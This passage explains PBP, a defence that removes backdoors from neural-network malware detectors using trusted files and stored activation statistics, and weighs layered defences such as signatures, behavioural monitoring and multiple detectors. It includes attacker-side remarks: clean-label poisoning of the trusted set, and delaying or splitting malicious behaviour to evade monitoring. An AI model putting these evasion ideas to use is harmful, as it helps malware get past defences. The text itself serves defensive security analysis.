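A vendor may discover a backdoor only after training, or may buy a network that already has one. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *PBP*, try to remove it without knowing the trigger. Their method, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, uses a small set of trusted files and the averages that many neural networks store about their own internal activity during training. Planted files shift these averages, which gives PBP something to look for. It works in three steps:

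1. It trains a fresh network on the trusted files, with a penalty whenever the network's internal averages and variances differ from those stored in the suspect network.
2. It identifies the neurons that this training pushes hardest and treats them as likely parts of the backdoor.
3. It adds a little noise to the suspect network's weights and trains it further on the trusted files. In every second round, it reverses the updates to the suspect neurons so that they unlearn what they had learned.

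According to the paper's abstract, PBP reduces attack success from 100% to "almost 0%", but on Windows files it reduced the success rate of Severi and colleagues' attack only from about 99% to between 15% and 18%. On Android, it reduced Jigsaw Puzzle's success rate to between 0.9% and 13.3%. These are still large improvements, especially on Windows, where ordinary further training on trusted files left the success rate above 99%.

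PBP also lowered accuracy on ordinary Windows files from about 99% to 96.5%. If the extra errors were spread evenly between malware and benign files, the vendor would get about 25,000 more false alarms on 999,000 benign files. In most experiments, the researchers set aside 10% of the training data for the repair, though the abstract says 1% is enough.

Both attacks were published before PBP, so neither was designed to withstand it. An attacker who knew about PBP might try to plant files among the trusted ones. In a clean-label attack, the planted files are harmless and correctly labelled, so even a vendor that vets its files carefully could accept some of them as trusted. PBP also works only on neural networks that store these averages, so it can't be used on boosted trees.

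Tests that only look for hidden triggers have worked less well. MNTD and Neural Cleanse both failed against the Jigsaw Puzzle attack, but PBP weakened it without reconstructing the trigger. Shapira and colleagues' simpler test, which uses known samples from each malware family, helps little when the backdoor protects only one file.

### Several layers in use

In its 2019 warning about Cylance, the CERT Coordination Center advised developers to keep using signatures and rules alongside machine learning, and to test their detectors with public attack toolkits. It advised customers to add checks elsewhere, for example on the email server or the web proxy that downloads pass through. Endgame, which sold a machine-learning detector, also recommended several layers of defence because an attacker with enough time can get past any single one. Neither organisation measured how much the extra layers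 help.

Signatures are useful against attacks that only add material, because the malicious code is still in the file. The signature has to be based on a distinctive piece of that code, since any addition changes a fingerprint of the whole file. Checking signatures takes little computing power and rarely flags harmless files, but it misses new malware, and attackers can defeat it by packing or rewriting the code.

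Behavioural monitoring watches what a program does after it starts. Adding familiar text to ransomware doesn't stop it from encrypting files, so most of the evasion attacks described earlier would not work against this defence. The monitoring uses some of the customer's computing power, and some damage may happen before it reacts. It can also raise false alarms on the office administration tool, which behaves like malware in some ways. Attackers can respond by delaying the harmful behaviour or spreading it across several programs.

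Detectors tend to share weaknesses, so running several helps less than it would if they failed independently. If three detectors each missed 10% of malware independently, only 0.1% would get past all three. At the transfer rates that McFadden and colleagues measured on Android, adding a second detector would stop only about half of the attacks that fooled the first. On Windows, some antivirus products share an engine, so buying two that do may add very little protection.

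Each added detector also produces its own false alarms. If a company blocks any file that at least one of three detectors flags, and each has a false positive rate of 0.1%, it could get almost 3,000 false alarms on 999,000 benign files, instead of the 999 from a single detector. Requiring two detectors to agree would reduce the false alarms, but the attacker would then have to fool only two of the three.
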